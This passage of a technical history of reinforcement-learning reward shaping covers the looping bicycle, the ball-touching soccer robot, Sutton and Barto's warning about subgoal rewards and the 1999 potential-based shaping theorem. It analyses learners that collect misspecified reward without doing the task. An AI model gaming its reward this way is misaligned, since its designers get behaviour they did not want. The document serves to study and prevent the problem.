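OBELIX had used a similar division into modules, but its designers had set the order of priority by hand. Dorigo and Colombetti's robots could learn the order, so the two had to write rewards for choosing between modules. Shalizi considers this the hard part, because the trainer judges each decision separately and the judgements must together produce the right overall behaviour. He still thinks doing this is much easier than programming the behaviour directly.

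Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reports that the training reduced the number of cycles a robot needed to learn. A small real robot, the AutonoMouse, learned to approach a light despite noise and deliberate damage. According to *Robot shaping*, the results of simulation carried over smoothly to real robots, though Shalizi notes that the simulated robots learned better.

### How a trainer can judge a step

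A program that trains a robot to approach a lamp can reward what the robot tries to do or what it achieves. To reward the attempt, it can, for example, reward the command to turn left whenever the lamp is on the left. To reward the result, it can reward any step after which the robot is closer to the lamp.

A robot can adapt to a fault such as swapped motor cables only if its trainer takes the results of its commands into account. With the cables swapped, the command to turn left makes the robot turn right. A trainer that rewards the command will teach the robot to turn away from the lamp, while one that rewards the result will teach it to give the opposite command, which turns it toward the lamp.

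A trainer that judges results can reward or punish the robot for changes the robot didn't cause. If the trainer measures progress by brightness, it rewards the robot for whatever it was doing when somebody turns up the lamp, and punishes it for a correct command when somebody pushes it backwards. As with Matarić's progress estimators, occasional errors of this kind tend to average out, but consistent ones do not.

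The trainer may also have better information than the robot. A ceiling camera can show a lamp that a box hides from the robot. If the lamp is behind the left and right sides of the box equally often, the trainer will reward a left turn in half of the runs and punish it in the other half. Each judgement is correct, but the robot's sensors show the same box in both cases, so on average it learns nothing about which way to turn. A trainer that used only the robot's sensors would avoid these contradictions but share the robot's errors.

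Sequences of actions create a similar difficulty. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) point out that a robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings cannot learn a proper sequence, in which the next action also depends on an internal state. A robot that has to visit one lamp and then another may need to move in opposite directions from the same spot, depending on whether it has reached the first. Shalizi notes that the reinforcement program may also have to take the robot's internal state into account. Otherwise it could punish a step that was right for the robot's current stage.

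### When the trainer's judgement becomes the goal

*Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, describes the reinforcement program as a high-level specification of the behaviour the designer wants, which learning translates into a working controller. An error in the reinforcement program therefore ends up in the robot's behaviour.

The robot in that paper could learn with a neural network that used only immediate rewards and punishments. The network gives each output bit a probability of being 1 and draws the bits at random. A reward makes the same bits more likely, and a punishment makes the opposite bits more likely, on the assumption that the opposite of a wrong action is right.

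Suppose that one bit controls the left wheel and the other the right, with 1 for forwards and 0 for backwards. The lamp is on the left, so the robot should turn left by running the left wheel backwards and the right wheel forwards. The network gives the two bits probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 of being 1, and it draws 1 for both, so the robot drives straight ahead. The trainer correctly punishes this, and the network lowers both probabilities, which makes reversing more likely. Because the punishment shows that the action was wrong but not which action would have been right, the network can find the turn only through the random draws.

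A trainer also has to decide what the robot should do when it has finished. A trainer that gives 1 for every step that brings the robot closer to the lamp and −1 for every other step will punish a robot that has arrived and stands still. Standing still for two steps earns −1 twice, while backing away and returning earns −1 and then 1. A learner that considers future rewards will move back and forth in front of the lamp. A learner that considers only immediate rewards will not plan to do this, but it cannot learn to stay at the lamp either, because staying never earns a reward.

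The pole balancer and the football robot had some protection against such mistakes. Their early training could be unhelpful, but a fall still brought a penalty and a goal still brought a reward, whatever the training schedule. A robot that receives only the trainer's rewards has no separate reward for completing the task, so if the trainer rewards useless steps, the best policy is to take them.

Urzelai and colleagues recognised this risk. When a trained robot fails to meet the original requirements, they wrote, it may not have learned what the trainer taught it, or it may have learned correctly but "has not been taught the right thing". They recommended testing the learning and the reinforcement program separately. In their own design, a module learned only while its performance was below a set level, such as 90 per cent positive signals, and the reinforcement program supplied those signals.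 If the program rewarded the wrong behaviour, a module that had fully learned it would score well and stop learning.

One remedy was to keep a reward for the goal alongside the trainer's rewards. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) combined delayed and immediate rewards in Q-learning to test whether learning is much faster with a trainer who can judge how useful an action is for reaching the goal. But the trainer's rewards can still outweigh the reward for the goal. With γ = 0.9, a trainer that gives 0.2 for every approved step can give a discounted total of 2 to a robot that never reaches the goal, twice as much as a final reward of 1. Whitehead had avoided this problem in 1991 by keeping his critic's comments out of the learner's estimates of return.

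## Learners that collected the reward and missed the task, 1998

Rewarding a learner for reaching a goal produces the intended behaviour only if no other behaviour can earn more reward. Two examples from the late 1990s became the standard illustrations of this problem. A simulated bicycle rode in circles instead of heading for its goal, and a soccer robot stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly. The bicycle's designers reported the circling themselves, but the soccer robot story is much harder to trace.

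### A bicycle that had to stay upright

The previous section described Jette Randløv's later method of changing a task's physics. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, taught a program first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal.

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) explained the balancing task to Danish readers. At each step the program received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The simulated front fork was vertical, which simplified the equations but made balancing harder. The only feedback was a punishment for falling. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv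 gave settings for balancing the same bicycle, with nine possible actions, a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 for every other step, and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

Randløv and Alstrøm used a learning method called Sarsa(λ). Its basic update differs from Q-learning in one term:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) ]

Here b is the action the learner takes in the next state y, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. Sarsa's estimates therefore account for the harm from the learner's own experiments, which matters on a bicycle because a random lean can end in a fall. The λ refers to fading traces like those in the 1983 pole balancer.

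In one training run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. Later in the run, the bicycle could stay up for 30 to 40 metres. After about 500 falls on average, the program could balance for 1,000 seconds, covering 2.8 kilometres at about 10 kilometres per hour.

### Riding in circles

The punishment for falling gave the learner no information about where to go. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start. A reward given only for arriving would have been very rare. If the goal were 10 metres wide and the bicycle rode straight in a random direction, it would hit the goal about once in 628 rides, and a beginner falls long before riding a kilometre.

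In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, quote the designers' explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On each lap, the program earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

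The program that learned to stay upright and reach the goal used two neural networks, one to balance the bicycle and one to steer it. Balancing and steering require different information. Randløv notes that a rider about to fall has to forget where the goal is and carry out a sequence of actions to recover, and that the bicycle's position might even distract the learner at that moment.

### What circling is worth

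Suppose that a learner receives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, with γ = 0.99. If it alternates between the two forever, starting with a step forward, its return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

If the learner goes straight to a goal 20 steps away, it earns (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ), or about 18.2, for the steps themselves. A goal reward G that arrives with the twentieth step adds γ¹⁹G, or about 0.83G. Going straight is better than alternating only if G is more than about 38.8. Alternating would still be the better choice if G were 20, twenty times the reward for a step.

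Even a goal reward G of 40 would not bring an ideal learner to the goal. It would do best to take 19 steps forward and then move back and forth just short of the goal. From there, taking the last step earns 1 + G, while stepping back and alternating forever earns γ/(1 − γ²), or about 49.7. The best policy therefore reaches the goal only if G is more than about 48.7.

The discount factor changes these numbers a great deal:

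| Discount factor | Alternating from the start | Going straight for 20 steps, without the goal reward | Goal reward above which the best policy reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 18.2 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 19.8 | 498.7 |

Raising γ makes endless circling more valuable, as it did in the corridor of five squares. Here the goal reward has to grow about tenfold to outweigh the circling each time 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of ten.

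The arithmetic explains why such a reward is dangerous, but not fully why the bicycle circled its starting point. With γ = 0.99 and a goal at least 70 steps away, going straight earns more than alternating even if the goal reward is 0. The bicycle's goal was much farther away. At 2.8 metres per second, the ride takes about 357 seconds, so it would be 357 steps long even at one decision per second, which is too few to keep a bicycle upright. Going straight would then earn about 97 for the steps alone, compared with 56 to 64 for circles of the reported sizes.

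If the first experiments used a fixed reward per step and a similar discount factor, the bicycle had not found the best policy for its reward, which would have been to ride towards the goal and, unless the goal reward was large enough, circle there. The program may have learned only to balance, which does not require riding straight. Its curves would have pointed towards the goal about half of the time and earned some reward, but to earn more it had to learn to hold a course. This is consistent with Randløv and Alstrøm's statement that the circles were rewarded. Behboudian and colleagues say that the loop the agent found was optimal, which would require a discount factor closer to 1 or a different form of reward.

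Without discounting, circling always eventually earns more than riding directly to the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example in which each step carries a penalty of 1, a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and the goal is worth 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1. The learner can repeat this without limit, so no finite goal reward can make the direct route better. The round trip would earn nothing if the bonus were exactly 2 and would lose reward if it were smaller, so a bonus of up to twice the step penalty doesn't make circling profitable.

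In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues built a simplified version of the bicycle problem and measured how the extra reward affected learning. Their learner started in one corner of a 20 by 20 grid and had to reach the opposite corner. It received a positive reward at the goal and, in one version, an extra 1 whenever it chose to move right or down. It used Sarsa with γ = 0.99 and took a random action on 10 per cent of its steps. Each run consisted of 100 attempts, and each attempt ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs, the learner with the extra reward got worse with practice, as it learned to collect the extra reward without reaching the goal.

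Their extra reward has another weakness, which the bicycle's reward may not have had. It depends on the action the learner chooses, regardless of the result. If the edge of the grid blocks movement, the learner can stand at the right-hand edge and choose "right" forever. It then earns 1 on every step, for a return of 100, without going in a circle.

The obvious fix is to penalize steps away from the goal as much as the designer rewards steps towards it. If a step forward gets 1 and a step back gets −1, a learner that alternates between them from the start gets a discounted return of 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5 instead of 50.3. The 1999 theorem generalized this idea using potential functions.

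### The soccer robot and its source

In the usual version of the soccer story, the designers want a robot to score goals and add a reward for getting the ball. The robot learns to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it continually without trying to score. Parr tells the story this way in his lecture slides but gives no source.

A small reward for touching the ball is enough to cause the problem. With γ = 0.99, a robot that receives 0.01 for a touch and touches the ball at every step has a return of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as from immediately scoring a single goal worth 1. If scoring takes 50 steps, the goal is worth about 0.61, and a touch reward of 0.0062 would be enough to match it.

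Researchers credit the story of a player that kept touching the ball to David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team called Darwin United in the 1998 RoboCup, a soccer competition for robots and simulated players. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention such a player, and neither does a longer version of the paper. The story therefore most likely reached other researchers through a personal communication from Andre or Teller.

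The players of Darwin United were not reinforcement learners either. They existed only in simulation, and Andre and Teller produced them by genetic programming, as Salon's *Software that writes software* (1999) also reported. In genetic programming, the computer scores each program in a population and makes new programs by combining and altering the better ones. Here each member of the population was a team of eleven small programs, scored after a game. No player adjusted its behaviour from step to step in response to rewards. If the story is about an early version of Darwin United, the robot was a simulated player that evolved. The story may instead describe a different experiment that Andre and Teller never published.

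Evolution can produce the same fault as reinforcement learning, because both select behaviour by a number that the designer defines. If the score for a game included a point for every touch of the ball, evolution would favour teams that touched it constantly, and a reinforcement learner would also come to prefer touching it.

Andre and Teller's published score shows how they avoided this. They had decided that goals alone were too rare to guide the search, and Andre and Teller compare scoring even once to finding a needle in a haystack. They therefore scored easier achievements as well, but kept their contributions very small. Lower scores were better:

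| Part of the score | Range or value |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | 0 to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | 0 to 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball in the opponents' half | 0 to 0.1 |
| Turning and running forward at least once | 0 if the player does both, otherwise a penalty of 1 |
| Scoring goals | −1 for each goal, down to −10 |
| Result of the game | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

Kicking could improve a team's score by at most 0.01 over the whole game, while one goal improved it by 1. The vibrating robot's rewards had the same ratio, but it received 0.01 for every touch and could keep collecting it forever. Once a Darwin United team had learned to score goals, the smaller parts of its score hardly mattered. They could still matter among teams that had not scored a goal, where the designers wanted them to help.

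Andre and Teller intended each part to outweigh all the smaller parts combined. This almost always holds, but it can fail at the limit for goals. A team that lost 11–10 would score 40 − 10 = 30 on the last two parts, the same as a team that drew 0–0, so their ranking would depend on the smaller parts.

The rule for kicking contains another safeguard. A player improved its kicking score only if it saw the ball roll a minimum distance, just beyond kicking range, so a player that stood beside the ball and tapped it would earn nothing. Andre and Teller do not explain this condition. They may have added it after watching a player do this, or they may have thought of it in advance.

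A new team also had to pass a series of tests, scoring first on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players that stood still and kicked the ball away, and then against the 1997 champions. A team that failed a test received the worst possible score for the games it missed. At the competition, Darwin United won one game, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams placed above it. The published score therefore produced a team that could compete, with no sign of the failure in the story.

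### The textbook's warning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two of the designers of the 1983 pole balancer, warned against rewarding subgoals in their 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. In their example, a designer should reward a chess program for winning, not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because the program might find a way to achieve the subgoals without winning. Their general rule is that the reward should specify what the learner is to achieve, not how.

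Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0.1 for each piece it takes, without discounting. If it wins after taking three pieces, its return is 1.3. If it takes 14 pieces and then loses to the remaining king and queen, its return is 1.4. The program would learn to pass up quick wins to go on capturing pieces. At 0.01 per capture, taking all 15 pieces other than the king would add only 0.15, so a win would always be worth more. A small enough bonus is safe in chess because the number of captures is limited, but a bicycle can ride in circles forever, so the bicycle learner's designers could not rely on such a limit.

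Randløv already knew the rule. Her Danish article, published in January 1998, recommends Sutton and Barto's book and mentions an electronic edition. She describes reinforcement learning as programming an agent through reward and punishment without telling it how to solve the task. Her example is chess, with no feedback during the game and a reward or punishment at the end. She and Alstrøm still added a reward for heading towards the goal, probably because the reward for reaching it was so rare.

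Sutton and Barto's rule prevents misspecified rewards of this kind, but it doesn't shorten the long search for a first success. It can also be hard to apply. Rewarding a delivery robot for each metre of progress tells it how to do its job, while penalizing it for each minute of delay may simply express what the customer wants. Both rewards encourage the robot to hurry, but only the first encourages it to drive back and forth.

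### How early failures reached print

Randløv and Alstrøm mentioned the circles in a few sentences about their first experiments. Their abstract describes a problem that they solved and does not mention that an earlier reward had failed. If they had found the working design first, or had not reported the earlier failure, the best-known example of a harmful shaping reward would not exist.

Other designers published only the rewards they had settled on. Lin, for example, did not describe what his survival agent had learned with the food rewards he tried and rejected. Andre and Teller may likewise have added their minimum distance for a kick to fix an earlier reward. Readers usually cannot tell from a finished reward function whether a condition was there from the start or added after a failure.

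*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), published only a year after the bicycle paper, refers in its abstract to "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping. This suggests that researchers had heard of some failures before they were described in detail, though a few memorable stories repeated by many people could have made the problem familiar.

The stories also changed as people retold them. In Parr's slides from 2024, the bicycle goes wrong because its designers add a reward for balancing, which builds up until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the reward for riding towards the goal. In the settings that Randløv published for the balancing task, staying upright earned 0, so no balancing reward could build up. The fault Parr describes could occur, but it would need a different fix, because a penalty for riding away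 from the goal would not stop the bicycle from collecting a reward for balance.

Later lists of misbehaving learners repeat the bicycle and soccer robot examples, which makes them better known but adds no evidence about how often early shaping rewards failed. To estimate that, we would need to know how many reward functions designers tried and how many they abandoned because the learner did the wrong thing. Designers rarely published those numbers, and they could not report failures they had not noticed.

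## The 1999 theorem on which added rewards are safe

The simulated bicycle gained extra reward by going in circles. A designer can prevent this by giving every state a number and adding rewards only for changes in that number, so that a learner loses the added reward it gained if it returns to where it was. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that added rewards of this kind never change which policies are best, and that no other kind is safe in every task.

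### Why the added rewards cancel

The designer's number for a state s is its potential, Φ(s), which usually expresses how promising the state is. For a step from s to the next state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the learner receives it on top of the task reward R. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that R and R + F have the same optimal policies for any choice of potentials, even a foolish one.

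The proof follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a run. Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, its first three shaping rewards contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, so the sum over a run of N steps is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017) writes out this sum in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

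If the run never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero along with γ^N, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does end, the first term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the run started, so it is the same for every policy and their ranking does not change.

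Klassen presents a second proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the correct Q-values. This gives the equation that defines the correct Q-values for the shaped task, so those values are the old ones minus Φ(s). The same subtraction works for any policy. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best possible under R + F is therefore also 0.1 below the best under R, which matters in practice because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

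According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already published the transformation behind this half of the result in 1975, and Ng, Harada and Russell established it again and added a partial converse.

### A goal 20 steps away

In the previous section's example with γ = 0.99, a learner 20 steps from its goal could get more reward by alternating between a step forward and a step back than by going straight to the goal.

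Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −20 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−19) + 20 = 1.19, and stepping back again earns −0.8. One round trip earns a discounted 1.19 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.398, and repeating it forever gives a discounted total of 0.398/(1 − 0.99²) = 20. Going straight to the goal also earns 20 in shaping reward, as the proof requires.

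| | 1 for a step towards the goal, 0 for a step away | 1 for a step towards the goal, −1 for a step away | Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight, without the goal reward | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Alternating forever | 50.3 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Goal reward above which the best policy reaches the goal | 48.7 | −1 | 0 |

With the potential, any positive goal reward is enough to make going straight the best policy, just as it is without shaping.

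The middle column shows why the formula needs the discount factor. Charging 1 for each step away stops the learner from alternating, but this reward still changes the task. If entering the goal were worth −0.5, the designer would want the learner to stay away, yet it would go there and take the last step for 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Leaving out γ gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a safe shaping reward. The rest is an ordinary reward for being in s′, here a penalty of 0.01 per step for each unit of distance from the goal. The penalty is small, but it gives the learner a reason to go to the goal even if reaching it earns no reward.

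### Why no other form is always safe

The second half of the theorem is about shaping rewards that no choice of potentials can produce. With such a reward, two routes between the same places can earn different totals. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that for any such reward, there is some task in which this difference changes the best policy.

Suppose that, in a task without discounting, a designer adds a one-time bonus of 0.3 for going through a doorway. A robot can reach its dock through the doorway or along a corridor. On a map where the energy penalty is 0.1 larger for the doorway route, the robot should take the corridor, but the bonus makes the doorway route better by 0.2. Someone who knows the bonus can always draw such a map by making the route without the bonus better by less than the bonus. If the designer instead used a potential of 0.3 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, the robot would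 gain 0.3 on entering the doorway and lose it on leaving, so no map could cause this problem.

The robot can collect the doorway bonus only once, so the bonus cannot make it go in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction between one-time and repeated bonuses for rewards written by language models. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which path is best, while a bonus at every step may also encourage the learner to put off finishing.

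An added reward that is not a difference in potential can still be safe in some tasks. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, such rewards may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In chess, for example, a bonus of 0.01 for each captured piece is not a difference in potential, since the player never loses it later, but it is too small to outweigh a win. A designer who knows the rules can check this. The theorem is for designers who don't know how their task will behave, which is usually why they are using reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* calls the second half of the theorem a partial converse because it rests on an assumption about which transitions are possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) described the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

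### The experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell tested two kinds of potential in simulated grids. In the first grid, the learner started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting.

They estimated that a learner heading for the goal would gain about 0.8 squares per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8, counting distance in horizontal and vertical moves. At 8 squares from the goal, the potential is −10. A move towards the goal raises it by about 1 on average, which cancels the penalty for the step, while a move away makes the total about −2. This difference appears after a single step, although the learner needs several samples to be sure of it because the results of moves are partly random. They also tried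 half this potential, which gives averages of about −0.5 for a move towards the goal and −1.5 for a move away.

In the second grid, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of flags it has collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 with no flags to −28 with one, −20 with two, −12 with three and −4 with all four. Each flag therefore earns 8, and reaching the goal earns the last 4. The learner cannot repeat any of these gains, because it never loses a flag. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

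In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) describe these experiments as showing faster learning. But they point out that Ng, Harada and Russell, like others who worked on shaping, had largely left open which shaping rewards speed up learning and which slow it down.

### Earlier rewards in the light of the theorem

The designers of the early robots did not know of this condition, and nobody reran their experiments with potential-based rewards. The comparisons here are therefore based on analysis of the published formulas.

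Matarić's homing estimator nearly meets the theorem's condition. Suppose its reward for moving nearer to home equals its punishment for moving farther away, and every step covers the same distance. Then, apart from the discount factor, its reward is the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to home. However, the estimator is active only when the robot has a puck. If the potential is 0 without a puck, grasping one 20 steps from home should bring a penalty of 20, which the rewards on the way home would cancel. Matarić's robots received no penalty for grasping, so a puck from 20 steps away brought more progress reward than one from 2 steps away. A learner that could choose among pucks might prefer the distant ones. Her robots had no behaviour for choosing a particular puck, so this flaw could hardly have shown.

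The intruder-avoidance estimator does not meet the condition. Suppose it gives a robot +1 for moving away from another robot and −1 otherwise, but only on steps that start within a metre of the other robot. A robot 1.05 metres away can move in to 0.95 metres without a penalty, because the step starts outside the limit. It then earns 1 for moving back out, and can repeat this forever. A reward based on a potential that rises with distance up to one metre and stays level beyond it would also penalize the move inward.

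But the theorem does not apply directly to Matarić's learner, which added up the rewards for each behaviour separately and did not maximise discounted return. If a robot moves eight steps towards home while wandering and then eight steps back while dispersing, the rewards cancel over the whole run. But her table records a gain of 8 points for wandering and a loss of 8 for dispersing, so wandering looks good. Balch used Q-learning, which estimates discounted return, so the theorem is a better guide to the progress term in his version.

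The soccer robot's bonus for touching the ball is easier to correct. With a potential of 0.01 beside the ball and 0 elsewhere, the robot would gain about 0.01 on arriving, lose 0.01 on leaving, and lose 0.0001 for each step it stayed there at γ = 0.99.

Potential-based shaping needs a separate task reward, which OBELIX's finder did not have. The finder could repeatedly collect its reward for approaching a wall. Deriving that reward from a potential would remove the gain from repetition, but if F is the only reward, every policy has the same return, so learning would not favor finding anything. The designers would first have had to add a task reward, such as one for pushing a box.

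Whether Lin's reward of 0.4 for food belongs in the task reward or should be added as a potential depends on what the designer wants. The potential would be 0.4 times the number of pieces the agent has eaten, and the total would be subtracted when the game ends. Food would then guide learning without affecting how much danger the agent should accept. Lin wanted the agent to collect food as well as survive, so food belonged in his task reward.

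### Wrong goals and final states

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the task reward even if that reward is badly chosen. If a child's task reward is attention, and only shouting gets it, shouting will still be the best policy whatever potential-based rewards a parent adds. The designer still has to get the task reward right.

Final states need more care than the original paper suggested. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the step into the first ending earns 1,000γ and the step into the second earns 100 + 10γ. The learner prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

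The cause is the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where the run ends and therefore on what the learner does. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last step, but this doesn't help, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. His solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. If a designer stops each run after a fixed number of steps, the state where the learner stops gets zero potential, but the same state keeps its usual potential when the learner passes through it mid-run.

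He shows that the mistake can also affect learners that act together. In a game where two players can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10, giving the worst outcome a large enough potential makes that outcome stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own behaviour.

Setting final potentials to zero preserves the best policy but can mislead a learner early in training. For example, suppose a bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres, and it falls 900 metres from the goal. The fall ends the run, so the potential jumps from −900 to 0 and the learner receives a shaping reward of 900. Staying upright would eventually bring the same discounted total of shaping rewards, but an inexperienced learner has only encountered the immediate reward for falling.

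### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potentials affect how a learner explores but not which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, in Q-learning with a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing different initial Q-values.

He compares two learners. The first starts with some table of estimates Q and receives shaping rewards. The second receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Suppose that both have the same experience, in which action a leads from s to s′ with task reward r. The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

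r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates are larger by Φ, so its correction is proportional to

r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, we can move it outside the brackets, and the two expressions are equal. The tables therefore still differ by exactly Φ after the update and, by induction, after every later update.

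The learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, because adding Φ(s) to every estimate in that state leaves those differences unchanged. Most common rules for choosing actions do this, including taking the action with the highest estimate on most steps and a random action on the rest. Wiewiora states that the result also holds for Sarsa and for learners with fading traces. He concludes that a designer whose learner stores its estimates in a table should set the initial estimates to the potentials instead of adding shaping rewards, but that shaping might still help when states are continuous.

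Good starting values can help a lot in the five-square corridor from the beginning. With γ = 0.9, suppose that the estimates for moving left and right in each square both start at the square's true value. Moving right leaves its estimate unchanged, while moving left lowers its estimate, so a robot that takes the action with the highest estimate tries each left move at most once. It reaches the dock within 11 steps on its first run, whereas a robot that moves at random needs 20 on average and can take arbitrarily long.

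Koenig and Simmons had shown that initial values below the true ones can make searches exponentially long, and Wiewiora warned that a badly chosen potential has the same effect. For example, the falling bicycle's potential is equivalent to an initial value of −900 for a state whose true value is at worst about −1, so the first fall looks like a great improvement.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a perfect potential can fail if the starting estimates don't suit it. They used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The best action then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has less, so in principle the learner needs to look only one step ahead. It learned quickly with starting estimates of 0, but took much longer to become steady. With estimates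 of −1 or 1, it had not settled after 100,000 steps.

If the learner's estimates start at −1, the first action it tries may turn out better than estimated even if it is a poor one, so the learner repeats it. If they start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. Initial estimates slightly below the values of the best actions worked best.

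Changing the starting estimates of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko change the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state raises the reward for each step between those states by b, without changing which of them the designer prefers. The effect on steps into a final state is different and can be large. If the bicycle's designer added 1,000 to the potentials of the non-final states, a fall 900 metres from the goal would bring a penalty of 100 instead of a reward of 900. But the step into the goal from one metre away would then bring a penalty of 999, which could discourage a learner from reaching the goal if the reward there were smaller than that.

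A smaller scale avoids these jumps but can penalise steps towards the goal. Suppose the potential runs from 0 at 1,000 metres to almost 1 just before the goal. With γ = 0.99, moving from 100 metres to 99 metres earns 0.99 × 0.901 − 0.9, or about −0.008. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always give the wrong sign to some small changes. These errors cancel over a whole run, but they can still mislead the learner's early choices.

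*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict. It also cites 2022 work that found shaping has no direct effect on efficiency when a learner mixes the best-looking action with random ones. Efficiency then depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are compared with the potentials.

### Why prompt rewards speed up learning

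Laud and DeJong used the reward horizon to explain why shaping helps. The horizon is roughly the number of decisions a learner must look ahead to tell from the rewards which action is best. In a task with a single reward at the end, the horizon can be as long as the task. If the immediate rewards always identify the best action, the horizon is one decision.

The horizon matters because a learner may have to compare every plan of that length. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans for a horizon of one, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten. Laud and DeJong designed a simple algorithm that makes these comparisons. Its learning time grows exponentially with the horizon and also depends on the size of the critical region, the states that a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states.

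They then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per attempt. They used a shaping reward that had worked well before and varied only how often the walker received it. In the delayed versions, the walker received the average of its shaping rewards at the end of each interval.

| Shaping reward | Attempts before the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
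| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each result is an average of ten runs. The comparison is good evidence that prompt rewards speed up learning, because only the delay changed and the content of the shaping reward stayed the same. The benefit depends on the shaping reward already being accurate, since a misleading reward after every action would also shorten the delay but would teach the wrong thing sooner.

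In his thesis, Laud called the ideal shaping reward "opportunity value", meaning the benefit of being in the state an action leads to instead of the state before it. Adding this reward reduces the horizon to one and preserves the best policy. Opportunity value is a difference between state values, so it matches the reward given by the perfect potential that Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested approximating. A designer who knew it exactly would already have solved the task, so in practice designers have to guess it.

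### A running humanoid

Most early tests of potentials used grids or other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot, which had to run at commanded speeds using ten leg joints. The baseline reward covered following the commands, moving smoothly and avoiding damage.

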